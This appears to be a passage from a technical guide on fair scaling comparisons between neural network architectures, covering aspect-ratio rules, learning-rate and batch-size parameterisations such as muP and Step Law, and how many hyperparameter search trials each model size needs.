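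*How to scale your HEP ML models* finds that the best ratio of width to depth drifts much more strongly, growing as the square root of the parameter count. It tested several shapes at 10, 30, 50 and 100 million parameters, each with its own best learning rate and batch size. The paper concludes that width should grow faster than depth, but the parameter formula implies that the best depth does not grow at all, because with s = 1/2 the exponent for depth is (1 - 1)/3 = 0.

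The data can't establish that depth should stay exactly constant. If the true exponent were 0.4, depth would grow by 17 per cent over the tenfold range of sizes, for example from six layers to seven. The loss curves are shallow around each optimum, so a one-layer difference would be hard to detect. An exponent of 0.19, as in Dey and colleagues' best shapes, would take the depth from six layers to about ten, which should be easier to detect. The two studies may disagree because jets differ from text, or because the physics models are mostly smaller.

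Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, fall in between. They conclude from 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. Since the parameter count N scales roughly as depth times width squared, N would grow as C^0.80 and the aspect ratio as about N^0.28. The 0.80 is a reason for caution, because Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent near 0.5 for compute-optimal models. Fahim and Karim also report that a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model of similar size. This gap is larger than the one Dey and colleagues measured for a jump to 179 layers, so part of it may come from settings that suited the shallower model better.

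In common terms, the rules and findings are:

| Rule or finding | Growth of aspect ratio | Growth of depth | Depth after a hundredfold increase in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed aspect ratio | None | N^0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Best shapes of Dey and colleagues | N^0.19 | N^0.20 | 2.6 times |
| Fahim and Karim | N^0.28 | N^0.15 | 2.0 times |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | N^0.5 | None | Unchanged |

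For a standard transformer on text, a fixed ratio of around 50 is a reasonable default over a hundredfold range of model sizes. If the optimal ratio grows as N^0.19, it changes by a factor of 2.4 over that range, so a ratio chosen for the middle of the range is off by a factor of about 1.5 at either end.

### How the selection of shapes affects a scaling law

Most scaling studies use models along a single line of widths and depths, which provides little evidence about other shapes. McLeish and colleagues built *Gemstones* to cover more of them. It contains 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, in 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 depths from 3 to 80. They trained each one on 350 billion tokens and saved it every 2 billion, which produced more than 4,000 checkpoints.

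With so many models, they could fit the same kind of scaling law to different subsets of them and see how the answer changed. The exponent below describes how fast the best parameter count grows with compute. The envelope method uses only the models with the lowest loss for their compute, and the formula method fits L(N, D) to all the selected checkpoints.

| Data in the fit | Method | Exponent |
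|---|---|---|
| Gemstones, all checkpoints | Envelope | 0.46 |
| Gemstones, first 100 billion tokens | Envelope | 0.50 |
| Gemstones, after 120 billion tokens | Envelope | 0.80 |
| Gemstones, all checkpoints | Formula | 0.70 |
| Gemstones, five models resembling Chinchilla models | Formula | 0.63 |
| Chinchilla, all data | Formula | 0.51 |
| Chinchilla, the five corresponding models | Formula | 0.61 |

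For a hundredfold increase in compute, the recommended model is 8 times as large if the exponent is 0.46 and 40 times as large if it is 0.80. The last four rows are the most relevant to comparisons. The exponents fitted to all the data in the two collections differ by 0.18. When the researchers selected five models from each with similar sizes, shapes and token counts, the difference shrank to 0.02. Much of the difference therefore came from the choice of models to fit. Two architectures could show a similar false difference if their ladders covered different shapes or lengths of training.

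*Gemstones* also reports that the best shape depends on whether the budget is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. Deeper models reached a lower loss for the same FLOPs. Among models with about a billion parameters and roughly equal training compute, benchmark accuracy rose as depth increased from 8 to 18 to 36 layers. However, wider models did better for the same number of GPU-hours. McLeish and colleagues attribute this partly to their software, which split each layer across processors instead of assigning different layers to different processors.

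Dey and colleagues argue that the learning-rate rule in *Gemstones* put deep models at a disadvantage and led to the conclusion that shallow models are best. But *Gemstones* favoured shallow models only when comparing them by GPU-hours; deep models did better per FLOP. If the rule did hurt deep models, that advantage should be larger than reported. However, some of the widest models had loss spikes during training, so the settings may have been poor at both extremes.

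### When the architectures prefer different shapes

All these results concern fairly standard transformers, and a comparison usually includes something else. *DepthBench* shows how much even a limited change can matter. It compares ten transformer variants at about 400 million parameters. Most of them differ in how a layer's output reaches later layers. A standard transformer adds each output to a single running total. Hyper-connections (HC) keep several running totals and mix them. Full AttnRes lets each layer choose among the outputs of all earlier layers, and Block AttnRes does this with groups of layers. The experimenters tuned the learning rate for each variant and obtained these losses:

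| Design | 16 layers, aspect ratio 76 | 32 layers, aspect ratio 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Making the network deeper and narrower hurts the standard design and helps the other two. Hyper-connections lead the standard design by 0.030 nats at 16 layers and by 0.083 at 32. If each design uses the better of its two shapes, the lead is 0.060.

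The shape can also reverse a ranking, as in the depth search in *SMELT*. Block AttnRes had its lowest loss, 2.715, at 20 layers, and its loss rose to 2.730 at 32. The loss of Full AttnRes fell steadily to 2.718 at 32 layers. Block AttnRes would therefore beat Full AttnRes under a rule that prescribed 20 layers but lose to it under one that prescribed 32.

The deeper models in this experiment used slightly more computation per token because they were narrower, which made their token tables smaller and left more parameters for the layers. The layers held 284 million parameters in the 16-layer models and 309 million in the 32-layer models. The experimenters repeated the test with a total of 300 million parameters in the layers at every depth, and hyper-connections and Full AttnRes still improved with depth.

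The best ratio of depth to width at one size may not be the best at another. At 1.6 billion parameters, hyper-connections no longer improved clearly with depth. *Depth Memory* (2026) reports the opposite change for its own design, which did best at moderate ratios with 400 million parameters but kept improving with depth at 1.6 billion. That contradicts the trend towards wider networks in standard transformers. The learning rate may partly explain the result, however, because the larger models all used a single untuned value, a quarter of the one used at 400 million, and a lower rate could suit deeper networks better.

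Some architectures lack some of the dimensions that a transformer rule sets. An LSTM has no attention heads, and its layers have about 8 × width² parameters instead of a transformer's 12 × width². LSTMs usually have few layers, so applying nanochat's rule would produce unusually deep ones. State-space models such as Mamba have a setting that attention lacks, the size of the running summary. A typical Mamba layer has about 6 × width² parameters, so two of them match one transformer layer of the same width. A transformer's aspect ratio of 64 therefore corresponds to 32 when counting Mamba layers.

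For mixture-of-experts transformers, the rule also has to set the number of experts, the size of each expert and the number that each token uses, and specify whether N means all stored parameters or only those active for one token. In a looped model, "depth" can mean the layers stored or the layers executed. For example, a model might store 12 layers and run each twice. If width is 64 times the stored depth, it is 768 and the layers hold 85 million parameters. If width is 64 times the executed depth, it is 1,536 and they hold 340 million. Both models satisfy "width equals 64 times depth", but the wider one does four times as much computation per token.

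### Using one rule, two rules or a shape sweep

Giving both architectures the same rule is reasonable when the new one changes only a small component, such as the function inside the feed-forward part. It also shows whether a developer could put the new component into an existing model without redesigning it. But *DepthBench* shows that even a modest change to the connections between layers can change the best shape. A shared rule derived from transformers favors the transformer if the new architecture needs a different shape.

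The alternative is to give each architecture the best rule known for it. This comes closer to comparing tuned frontiers and works even if the architectures have different dimensions. But more work has usually gone into the transformer's rule, so the experimenter may have to put extra work into the rival's. Indexing the models by compute per token instead of depth also helps, because it gives every architecture a comparable model at each step.

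The experimenter can check whether either choice is adequate with a shape sweep, which trains several shapes at one size near each end of the ladder. With widths in multiples of 128, nanochat's formula for N allows the following five shapes at two sizes. The parameter counts in each column are within 4 per cent of that of the 12-layer or 24-layer model.

| About 85 million parameters | About 680 million parameters | Aspect ratio |
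|---|---|---|
| 27 layers × 512 | 54 layers × 1,024 | 19 |
| 17 layers × 640 | 34 layers × 1,280 | 38 |
| 12 layers × 768 | 24 layers × 1,536 | 64 |
| 9 layers × 896 | 18 layers × 1,792 | 100 |
| 7 layers × 1,024 | 14 layers × 2,048 | 146 |

Testing all five shapes for two architectures takes 20 runs, not counting runs to tune the learning rate. Testing only the middle three takes 12, and the experimenter can add more shapes if the lowest loss falls at an edge. The learning rate must suit both the deep and the wide shapes, or the sweep will repeat the problem Dey and colleagues found.

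Fitting a parabola to loss against the logarithm of the aspect ratio then estimates the best shape at each size. Two sizes are rarely enough to measure precisely how that shape drifts with size. If each optimum is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, an eightfold range of sizes leaves an uncertainty of about 0.23 in the exponent s, so the experiment could not distinguish a constant ratio from the N^0.19 in Dey and colleagues' results. A third size, far from the other two, would help if the experimenter plans to extrapolate beyond the ladder.

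For the comparison, the excess loss matters more than the exponent. The excess loss is the difference between the loss at the prescribed shape and the lowest point of the parabola. Suppose architecture A's excess loss under the rule is 0.003 nats at the small size and 0.004 at the large one, while B's is 0.010 and 0.025. The rule then puts B at a disadvantage of 0.007 nats at the small size and 0.021 at the large one. This makes B's curve look too flat, so B needs its own rule. If the two architectures have about the same excess loss at each size, the shared rule is good enough, even if it isn't the best one for either.

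## Setting learning rate and batch size by rule

Once the shapes are fixed, each model in a one-parameter family still needs a learning rate and a batch size. The best learning rate depends on the width because each output of a hidden layer is a weighted sum of as many inputs as the layer is wide. AdamW, the usual optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. These moves tend to push the output in the same direction, so doubling the width doubles the change in the sum, and halving the learning rate brings the change back to its original size.

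Depth has a similar effect, because a deeper network adds up the changes from more layers. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right direction, which allows larger steps. A longer run has more steps, so each can be smaller, which leaves less random error at the end. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, saw the effects of batch size and run length in a transformer with 160 million parameters. With 32 sequences per batch, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 after 2.5 billion tokens. At 5 billion tokens, it was 0.001 for batches of 32, 0.003 for 128 and 0.01 for 512.

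Using the same learning rate at every model size is therefore also a rule, and often a poor one. Suppose the width grows from 512 to 2,048 while batch size and token count stay the same. If the best rate halves with each doubling of the width, a rate tuned on the smallest model is four times too high for the largest. According to the ArchSpace formulas, that error raises the loss by about 0.03 nats.

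*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin et al., 2025) compared two families of models with the same architecture. The scaling rules for both families adjusted the hyperparameters for width and depth, but only one family's rules also adjusted them for the length of training. That family did better at scale, and its fitted curve levelled off at a lower value. A reader who didn't know that the rules differed could have concluded that it had a better architecture.

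### Rules that keep the optimum in place

A parameterisation is a set of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates with its size, so that the same base learning rate works best at every size. The experimenter tunes the base rate on a small model and reuses it on larger ones. The best-known example is muP, short for maximal update parameterisation. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used it to transfer settings from a model with about 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 per cent of the compute used to train the large model.

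The learning rate is not the only setting that has to change. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, explain that the initial weights, learning rate and width together determine whether a very wide network learns new internal features or barely moves from its starting point. muP's factors keep the layers learning as the width grows. CompleteP, from Dey and colleagues, extends this to depth. With w for the width ratio between the large and small model, and l for the depth ratio, the main multipliers are:

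| Setting | Standard | muP | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial hidden weights | 1 | 1/w | 1/w |
| Learning rate of hidden weights | 1 | 1/w | 1/w |
| Learning rate of the input table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight decay of hidden weights | 1 | w | w |
| Each layer's contribution to the running total | 1 | 1 | 1/l |
| Final output, before conversion to probabilities | 1 | 1/w | 1/w |

The input table keeps the same learning rate at every width because each token selects a single row, so no sum grows with the width. Weight decay rises with the width because the usual software multiplies it by the learning rate, which falls with the width, so their product stays constant.

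Settings can also transfer across model sizes under parameterisations other than muP. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained tens of thousands of models with up to 27 billion parameters, using four parameterisations and three optimizers. All four parameterisations allowed transfer if each type of layer had a suitable learning-rate rule, and the standard parameterisation with such rules outperformed muP. An architecture can therefore have a good scaling rule even if no one has derived muP for it.

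Later work has concentrated on depth, batch size and training length. Researchers agree less about depth than about width. CompleteP belongs to a group of rules that multiply each layer's contribution by l^-α, with α between 0.5 and 1, and the hidden learning rate by an extra l^(α-1). Dey and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed stable as they added layers only with α = 1, which is CompleteP. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that both α = 0.5 and α = 1 worked, with 0.5 slightly better for their largest model. Their transformers had extra normalisation inside the attention layers, but transfer with α = 0.5 still worked when they removed it. They also noticed that the public CompleteP code doesn't follow the published rule for a small constant in AdamW, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

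Mlodozeniec and colleagues call their version Complete(d)P. It adds factors for the batch ratio b and the token ratio t:

- The learning rate and weight decay each get an extra factor of √(b/t).
- AdamW averages its information over recent steps. Two settings, β1 and β2, control how far back the averages reach, and the rule multiplies 1 - β1 and 1 - β2 by b/t.

If the batch size is fixed, training on four times as many tokens halves the best learning rate. If the batch size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the learning rate does not need to change with the token count. Whether a ladder can use a constant base learning rate therefore depends on its batch size rule. The proportional rule is likely to fail at very large batch sizes. The experiments covered only one dataset and one type of schedule.

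Suppose an experimenter has tuned a model with 8 layers and a width of 512, and wants settings for 24 layers and a width of 1,536. Width and depth both triple, so the parameters in the layers grow 27-fold, from 25 to 680 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, the token count grows by the same factor. With the batch tripled from 125,000 to 375,000 tokens, the number of steps rises from about 4,000 to 36,000. The factor √(b/t) is √(3/27), or 1/3.

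| Setting | Small model | Factor | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden weights | 0.0045 | 1/3 × 1/3 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate of the input table | 0.0045 | 1/3 | 0.0015 |
| Weight decay of hidden weights | 0.1 | 3 × 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of initial hidden weights | 0.02 | 1/√3 | 0.0115 |
| Each layer's contribution | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| β1 | 0.9 | 1/9, applied to 1 - β1 | 0.989 |
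| β2 | 0.95 | 1/9, applied to 1 - β2 | 0.994 |

Reusing 0.0045 everywhere would make the rate nine times too high for the hidden weights and three times too high for the input table, so no single rate would be right for both.

Transfer works less well for very detailed tuning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned 13 types of component separately on a model with 50 million parameters. Tuning one value for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. After transfer to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it needed only about 1.3 times as much. If only one architecture in a comparison is tuned by component, its lead will shrink as the models grow, and its scaling curve will look too flat.

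### Formulas fitted to small experiments

The alternative is to find the best settings by search at several small sizes, fit a power law to them and extrapolate. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 models for a formula they call Step Law. The models used in the fit had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. With N for parameters outside the token tables and D for tokens, the result was:

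best learning rate = 1.79 × N^-0.713 × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

For 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.0025 and a batch of about 119,000 tokens. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the learning rate falls to 0.0010 and the batch grows to 442,000 tokens. Unlike muP, the formula sets one learning rate for the whole network and requires no changes to the model code.

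To test Step Law, Li and colleagues trained 120 versions of a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, each with different settings. Step Law's choice came within 0.1 per cent of the lowest loss, while earlier formulas missed it by 0.4 to 1 per cent. At a loss of 2 nats, these gaps are 0.002 nats and 0.007 to 0.019 nats. The test favoured Step Law because Li and colleagues had fitted it to the same kind of data and schedule. But it also shows how much higher an architecture's loss can be when its settings come from a formula fitted under other conditions.

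Several other groups have fitted laws of this kind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published one in 2024. Filatov and colleagues (2025) fitted theirs with the optimizer Scion, and von Rütte and colleagues (2025) used LaProp on language models that generate text by gradually removing noise. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, repeated the Step Law experiment with transformers of 0.25 to 2 million parameters. The particle-physics guide, *How to scale your HEP ML models*, fitted a law using jet data. In the table, C is training compute.

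| Study | Optimizer | Best batch size grows as | Best learning rate changes as |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AdamW | C^0.327 | C^-0.125 |
| Li and colleagues | AdamW | D^0.571 | N^-0.713 × D^0.307 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | AdamW | D^0.931 | N^-0.508 × D^0.238 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | LaProp | D^0.823 | D^0.281 |
| Filatov and colleagues | Scion | D^0.45 | D^-0.28 |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | AdamW | D^0.45 | D^0.10 |

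### Why the exponents disagree

The learning rate rises with more data in four of these laws and falls in the other two. Part of the conflict arises because DeepSeek increased model size and data together, and larger models need lower rates. Shulgin and colleagues and the physics guide both list DeepSeek's exponents as powers of the token count, but Li and colleagues give them as powers of compute. If N and D grow in equal proportion, C grows as D², so DeepSeek's learning rate falls as D^-0.25 and its batch size grows as D^0.65. Along the same path, the learning rate also falls under Step Law, as D^-0.41, and under the law of Romanyukov and colleagues, as D^-0.27.

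Whether the best learning rate rises or falls as the amount of data D grows also depends on the batch size B. In the main physics experiments, the best learning rate scaled as B^0.43 × D^-0.10. With a fixed batch size, it therefore falls as D^-0.10. But the best batch size grew as D^0.45, and if the batch size grows at that rate, the best learning rate rises as D^(0.43 × 0.45 - 0.10), or about D^0.1.

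Shulgin and colleagues tried to derive the exponents from theoretical bounds on how fast optimizers converge. With the model size and AdamW's averaging settings fixed, they predict that the best batch size grows as D^0.5 and the best learning rate falls as D^-0.25, where D is the amount of training data. The theory also reproduces the square-root relation between batch size and learning rate. They acknowledge that it does not explain why the best learning rate rises with D in Step Law.

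Their analysis also gives a reason for the wide range of batch exponents, from 0.45 to 0.93. If the experimenter retunes the learning rate and the averaging for each batch size, many batch sizes do almost equally well. The curve of loss against batch size is then nearly flat and its lowest point is hard to locate, so small random differences can change the fitted exponent a lot. The flatness also means that an error in the batch size raises the loss only slightly, as long as the learning rate matches the batch actually used. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead fits the loss itself, with separate terms for the number of steps and the batch size, and derives the growth of the best batch size from that fit.

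"Learning rate" also means different things in different studies. All of these laws predict the peak rate, but schedules differ in how far they lower it by the end of training. Li and colleagues compared a schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak with one that always ended at 0.00001. The best peak was lower under the first, because a high peak then also meant a high final rate. In networks that use muP, a law can describe either the base rate or the rate after the width correction, and *Power Lines* (2025) notes that published laws differ on this. With a fixed aspect ratio, muP makes the hidden layers' learning rate fall as N^-0.33 even if the base rate never changes, so applying Step Law's N^-0.713 to a muP base rate would correct for size twice.

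Finally, a law may not hold outside the conditions that produced it. Romanyukov and colleagues found that Step Law set the learning rate about four times too high for their tiny models, which raised the loss by 3.6 per cent in their first round of experiments. They confirmed that the best batch size depends on the amount of data and not on the number of parameters, but found that it grew much faster with data than in Step Law. Model size may not be the only cause of the learning-rate gap, because their formula still gives about half of Step Law's rate when extended to 59 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, near the bottom of Step Law's range. Training on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens could account for some of the gap. They also used a single random seed.

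To compare architectures, the experimenter should therefore fit the scaling law separately for each one, using the actual data, optimizer and schedule. That takes many runs, though *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the exponents with less compute.

### The particle-physics procedure

*How to scale your HEP ML models* combines the two approaches, using a parameterisation to account for model size and a fitted law to account for batch size and data.

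The procedure first applies CompleteP's multipliers and checks that they work. The experimenters trained networks of seven widths at two depths, and of five depths at two widths, each with a range of learning rates. All runs used batches of 500 jets and 20 million jets in total. For each combination of width and depth, they fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate.

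The best base learning rate was the same at every width but fell with depth, roughly as depth^(-0.46 ± 0.05). CompleteP was supposed to make a depth correction unnecessary. The experimenters rounded the exponent to -0.5 and divided the learning rate by the square root of the depth ratio, so a network four times as deep gets half the rate. The α = 0.5 rule prescribes the same learning-rate factor. The guide does not establish why the correction was needed, though jets differ from text and the networks were mostly shallow.

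Next, they chose one reference network and varied batch size, number of jets and learning rate together. The best rates followed

best rate = base × (batch / 500)^κ × (20 million / jets)^λ

They fitted this separately for a network trained on jet classification alone and for one with four side tasks:

| Training objective | Base rate | κ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.00029 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
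| With side tasks | 0.00061 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Both values of κ are close to the square-root rule for batch size, but λ is far below the 0.5 in Complete(d)P. With a hundred times the data and the same batch size, Complete(d)P would cut the learning rate to a tenth, while the fit for the network with side tasks would cut it only to 64 per cent. Copying a rule for training length from text to another kind of data could therefore cause a large error.

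After setting the learning rate, they looked for the best batch size. For the network with side tasks, the best size grew as the square root of the number of jets. For classification alone, almost any batch size gave the same loss as long as the run had enough steps, so the choice could depend on hardware speed.

The experimenters then used the formulas for every other network. Suppose one is twice as deep as the reference and trains on 2 billion jets in batches of 2,000. With side tasks, the rate is

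0.000605 × 4^0.43 × 100^-0.10 × 2^-0.5 ≈ 0.0005

For classification only, the learning rate is about 0.0002. A formula fitted to one objective would be wrong by a factor of 2.5 for the other, even though the layers are identical. The factor is 2.1 at the reference settings, so the error from a shared formula would grow along the ladder of model sizes.

The study used 1,719 of its 2,938 runs to check the transfer, fit the laws and find the best shapes. These tuning runs took only about 5 per cent of the GPU-hours because nearly all of them were small.

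### When the other architecture is not a standard transformer

muP's factors depend on how many inputs each part of a network adds up, so they carry over easily to ordinary matrix multiplications. Other components can need new rules. The normalisation that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used inside attention shares its parameters across all heads. Adding heads therefore changes how many signals act on each of these parameters, and the small constant in AdamW needs a different correction there.

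Vankadara and colleagues (2024), in *On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models*, showed that under the usual muP rules, the layers of state-space models such as Mamba stop learning features properly as they become very wide. They derived replacement rules that let the best settings transfer.

Dey and colleagues left mixture-of-experts models out of CompleteP, but *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki et al., 2025) derives a version of muP for increasing their width. The number of experts raises a separate problem. If each token uses 2 of 64 experts, each expert processes on average only 1/32 of the batch, so its gradient is noisier than one computed from the full batch. Li and colleagues report that Step Law also works for mixture-of-experts models with different proportions of active parameters, so it is a reasonable starting point.

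However the rule was derived, the experimenter can test transfer directly by sweeping the learning rate at two sizes. For example, they can train a small model and a model four times as wide at five base rates each, spaced by factors of two, with the same depth, batch size and number of tokens. Fitting a parabola to the results at each width gives the best base rate. Two more sweeps, one with a deeper version of the small model and one with the small model trained on more tokens, test the rules for depth and number of tokens. The test takes 20 runs per architecture, or 60 with three random seeds.

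The acceptable amount of drift depends on the range of model sizes. Suppose the best base learning rate falls by a factor of 1.5 when the width quadruples. With the sensitivity that ArchSpace measured for Qwen3.5, keeping the old rate raises the loss by only 0.002 nats. Over a sixteenfold range of widths, the rate would be off by a factor of 2.25, raising the loss by about 0.008 nats. That would be acceptable if both architectures drifted by the same amount, but not if the experimenter is looking for a difference of 0.01 nats.

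The test runs should resemble the real ones. Dey and colleagues found that the loss depended strongly on the learning rate in runs of 300 million tokens without weight decay, but much less in runs with 20 tokens per parameter and well-chosen weight decay and batch size. Short runs make drift easier to see but can exaggerate how much it raises the loss.

Even if both architectures pass the test, each needs its own base rate, tuned on its own small model. If one architecture fails and its best rate drifts steadily, the experimenter can fit a correction, as the physics guide did for depth. If the drift follows no clear pattern, the experimenter can't extrapolate it reliably, so that architecture needs a separate search at each size.

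## Tuning each model at each size

Lourie and colleagues measured how much searching it takes to tune each model size separately. In the main experiment of *Small-Scale Experiments*, they trained about 3,800 transformers with 4 to 268 million parameters. They tried to predict how the best settings change with size but found no model that did so consistently, so they searched each size independently.

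### Setting up the search

The experimenter lists the nuisance hyperparameters of each architecture and gives each one a range. Lourie and colleagues used these ranges at every size:

| Setting | Range | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.1 | Logarithmic |
| Batch size | 64 to 4,096 sequences | Powers of two |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 1 | Logarithmic |
| Warmup, as a share of all steps | 0.001 to 0.125 | Logarithmic |
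| β1 | 0.7 to 0.999 | Logit |
| β2 | 0.9 to 0.9999 | Logit |
| Base of the position encoding | 1,024 to about 1 million | Logarithmic |

On a logarithmic scale, as many trials fall between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01. A logit scale spreads out values close to 1, which suits β1 and β2 because raising either from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the optimizer average over ten times as many steps.

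The search can also include the network's shape. In a second set of experiments, Lourie and colleagues chose the number of layers and heads at random, then calculated the width that kept the compute per token on target. This let the shape vary without changing the model's size.

For each architecture at each size, the procedure is:

1. Draw settings at random from the ranges, and train one model with each draw to the end of its learning-rate schedule.
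2. Plot the final loss against each setting. If several of the best trials lie near the end of a range, extend the range and run more trials in the new part.
3. Retrain the best few configurations with new random seeds, and use the average loss of the reruns.
4. Record the ranges, the sampling method, the number of trials (including failed ones) and every final loss.

The added part of an extended range needs the same density of trials as the original range. The learning-rate range above spans four factors of ten, so 100 trials give about 25 per factor of ten, and extending the range by another factor of ten takes about 25 more.

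Researchers often skip the last step. Godbole and colleagues complain that people rarely publish the recipes they actually use. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) surveyed fifty language-processing papers from 2018 and found that 74 per cent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent gave the number of trials and 8 per cent the search ranges.

One search can cover several training lengths. Lourie and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup, saved each model at eight points, and continued from each point with a short run that lowered the rate to almost zero. Getting all eight results took 2.1 times the compute of the constant-rate run alone, whereas eight separate runs would have taken 5.6 times. Choosing the best settings separately for each length, instead of following the single best run, halved the squared error of the curve's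 predictions for the largest model.

### Random trials and grids

A grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, pointed out that nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of each setting. If only one setting matters much, two thirds of the trials are nearly repeats. Nine random trials test nine values of each setting, so the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which one matters. In their experiments with neural networks, random search matched or beat grid search in a small fraction of the computing time.

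Grids work well for one or two settings. ArchSpace uses a grid of four learning rates by four batch sizes, which is reasonable if both settings matter and the rest are already close to their best values. But a grid with four values for each of the seven settings above would take 16,384 runs.

Random trials can leave gaps in the search space by chance. Quasi-random search spreads trials more evenly, and Google's *Quasi-random search* likens it to a "jittered, shuffled grid search". Adaptive tuners use earlier results to choose the next trial, which often finds good settings sooner. However, their trials depend on each other, so the results don't directly show what a shorter or longer search would have found. Independent random trials do show this, so they can be used to check how complete a search is.

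### How many trials a size needs

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They repeated this with different amounts of tuning:

| Configurations tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Not yet reliable |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

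They trace this to the sensitivity of small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 134 million, 28.1 per cent did. If a share p of configurations is good enough, the chance that k random trials include at least one of them is

1 - (1 - p)^k

Four trials therefore succeed 28 per cent of the time at 4 million parameters and 73 per cent of the time at 134 million. The smaller model needs 16 trials to reach the same 73 per cent. A 95 per cent chance takes 37 trials for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

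At 4.4 characters per token, a tolerance of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token. That is ten times the gap between A and B in the opening case, so a search can easily meet this tolerance and still be useless for comparing architectures.

### Checking whether the search has reached the optimum

To estimate how many configurations meet a stricter tolerance, the experimenter needs to know how the losses are distributed near the optimum. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived a formula for this. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. The settings with an excess loss below t therefore fill a region whose width grows as √t in every direction that matters. With γ such directions, its volume grows as t^(γ/2), and the share of random trials with a loss below y is

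F(y) = ((y - α)/(β - α))^(γ/2)

Here α is the best attainable loss, β describes how sparse the good configurations are, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number searched. Adding normally distributed noise for the random seed gives the paper's noisy quadratic distribution.

The researchers tested the formula on 1,024 runs each of a language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. The formula fitted the best 44, 57 and 34 per cent of the runs respectively. They also retrained eight configurations of the image classifier 128 times each. For all but the worst configurations, the variation between seeds was normally distributed and about the same size from one configuration to another, so an experimenter can estimate it by rerunning a few good configurations.

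To check a search, the experimenter fits the distribution to the losses below some threshold and compares the two. If the fit is good and the lowest loss is close to α, the search has probably come near the optimum. If no threshold gives a good fit, the search has probably missed the optimum. With 48 trials, the formula gave useful confidence bands even for longer searches, while a method that did not assume the formula gave none beyond 8 trials.

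The check is hardest to use on small models, where it matters most. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted only the best 7 to 8 per cent of fully trained models at 4 million parameters, but the best half at 268 million. A search of 64 trials at 4 million parameters would therefore leave about five points to fit.

The effective number of hyperparameters fell to one as the models grew, but longer training affected it much less. Lourie and colleagues calculate that if a search with two effective hyperparameters needs 100 trials to come within a given distance of the optimum, a search with one needs about 14 and one with three needs about 858. They note that the trend might differ under a parameterisation such as muP, which they did not test.

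Assuming two effective hyperparameters for small models and one for larger ones, they calculate that 0.8 per cent of configurations at 4 million parameters and 8.9 per cent at 134 million are within 0.01 bits per character (about 0.03 nats per token) of the best loss. For the smaller model, the chance of finding at least one of these configurations is 12 per cent with 16 trials, 40 per cent with 64 and 87 per cent with 256. These estimates ignore seed noise, but they fit the finding that 64 configurations per size gave a rough scaling law and 256 gave an accurate one.

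### Equal trials at every size can steepen the curve

Running the same number of trials at every size seems even-handed, but it leaves small models further from their optimum. The formula gives an idea of how much this matters. With two effective hyperparameters, the best of k trials has an expected excess loss of

(β - α)/(k + 1)

With one, it is

2(β - α)/((k + 1)(k + 2))

which shrinks much faster. The shares of 7.9 and 28.1 per cent both imply that β - α is about 1.27 bits per character.

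Suppose an experimenter measures the scaling exponent from two sizes, 4 and 134 million parameters, with 32 training tokens per parameter. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the reducible losses on the tuned frontier would be 4.62 and 1.34 nats, and the true exponent would be 0.178. If the irreducible loss is known, equal numbers of trials give these results:

| Trials at each size | Excess loss at 4 million | Excess loss at 134 million | Measured exponent |
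|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.227 | 0.025 | 0.182 |
| 64 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.180 |
| 256 | 0.015 | 0.0001 | 0.179 |

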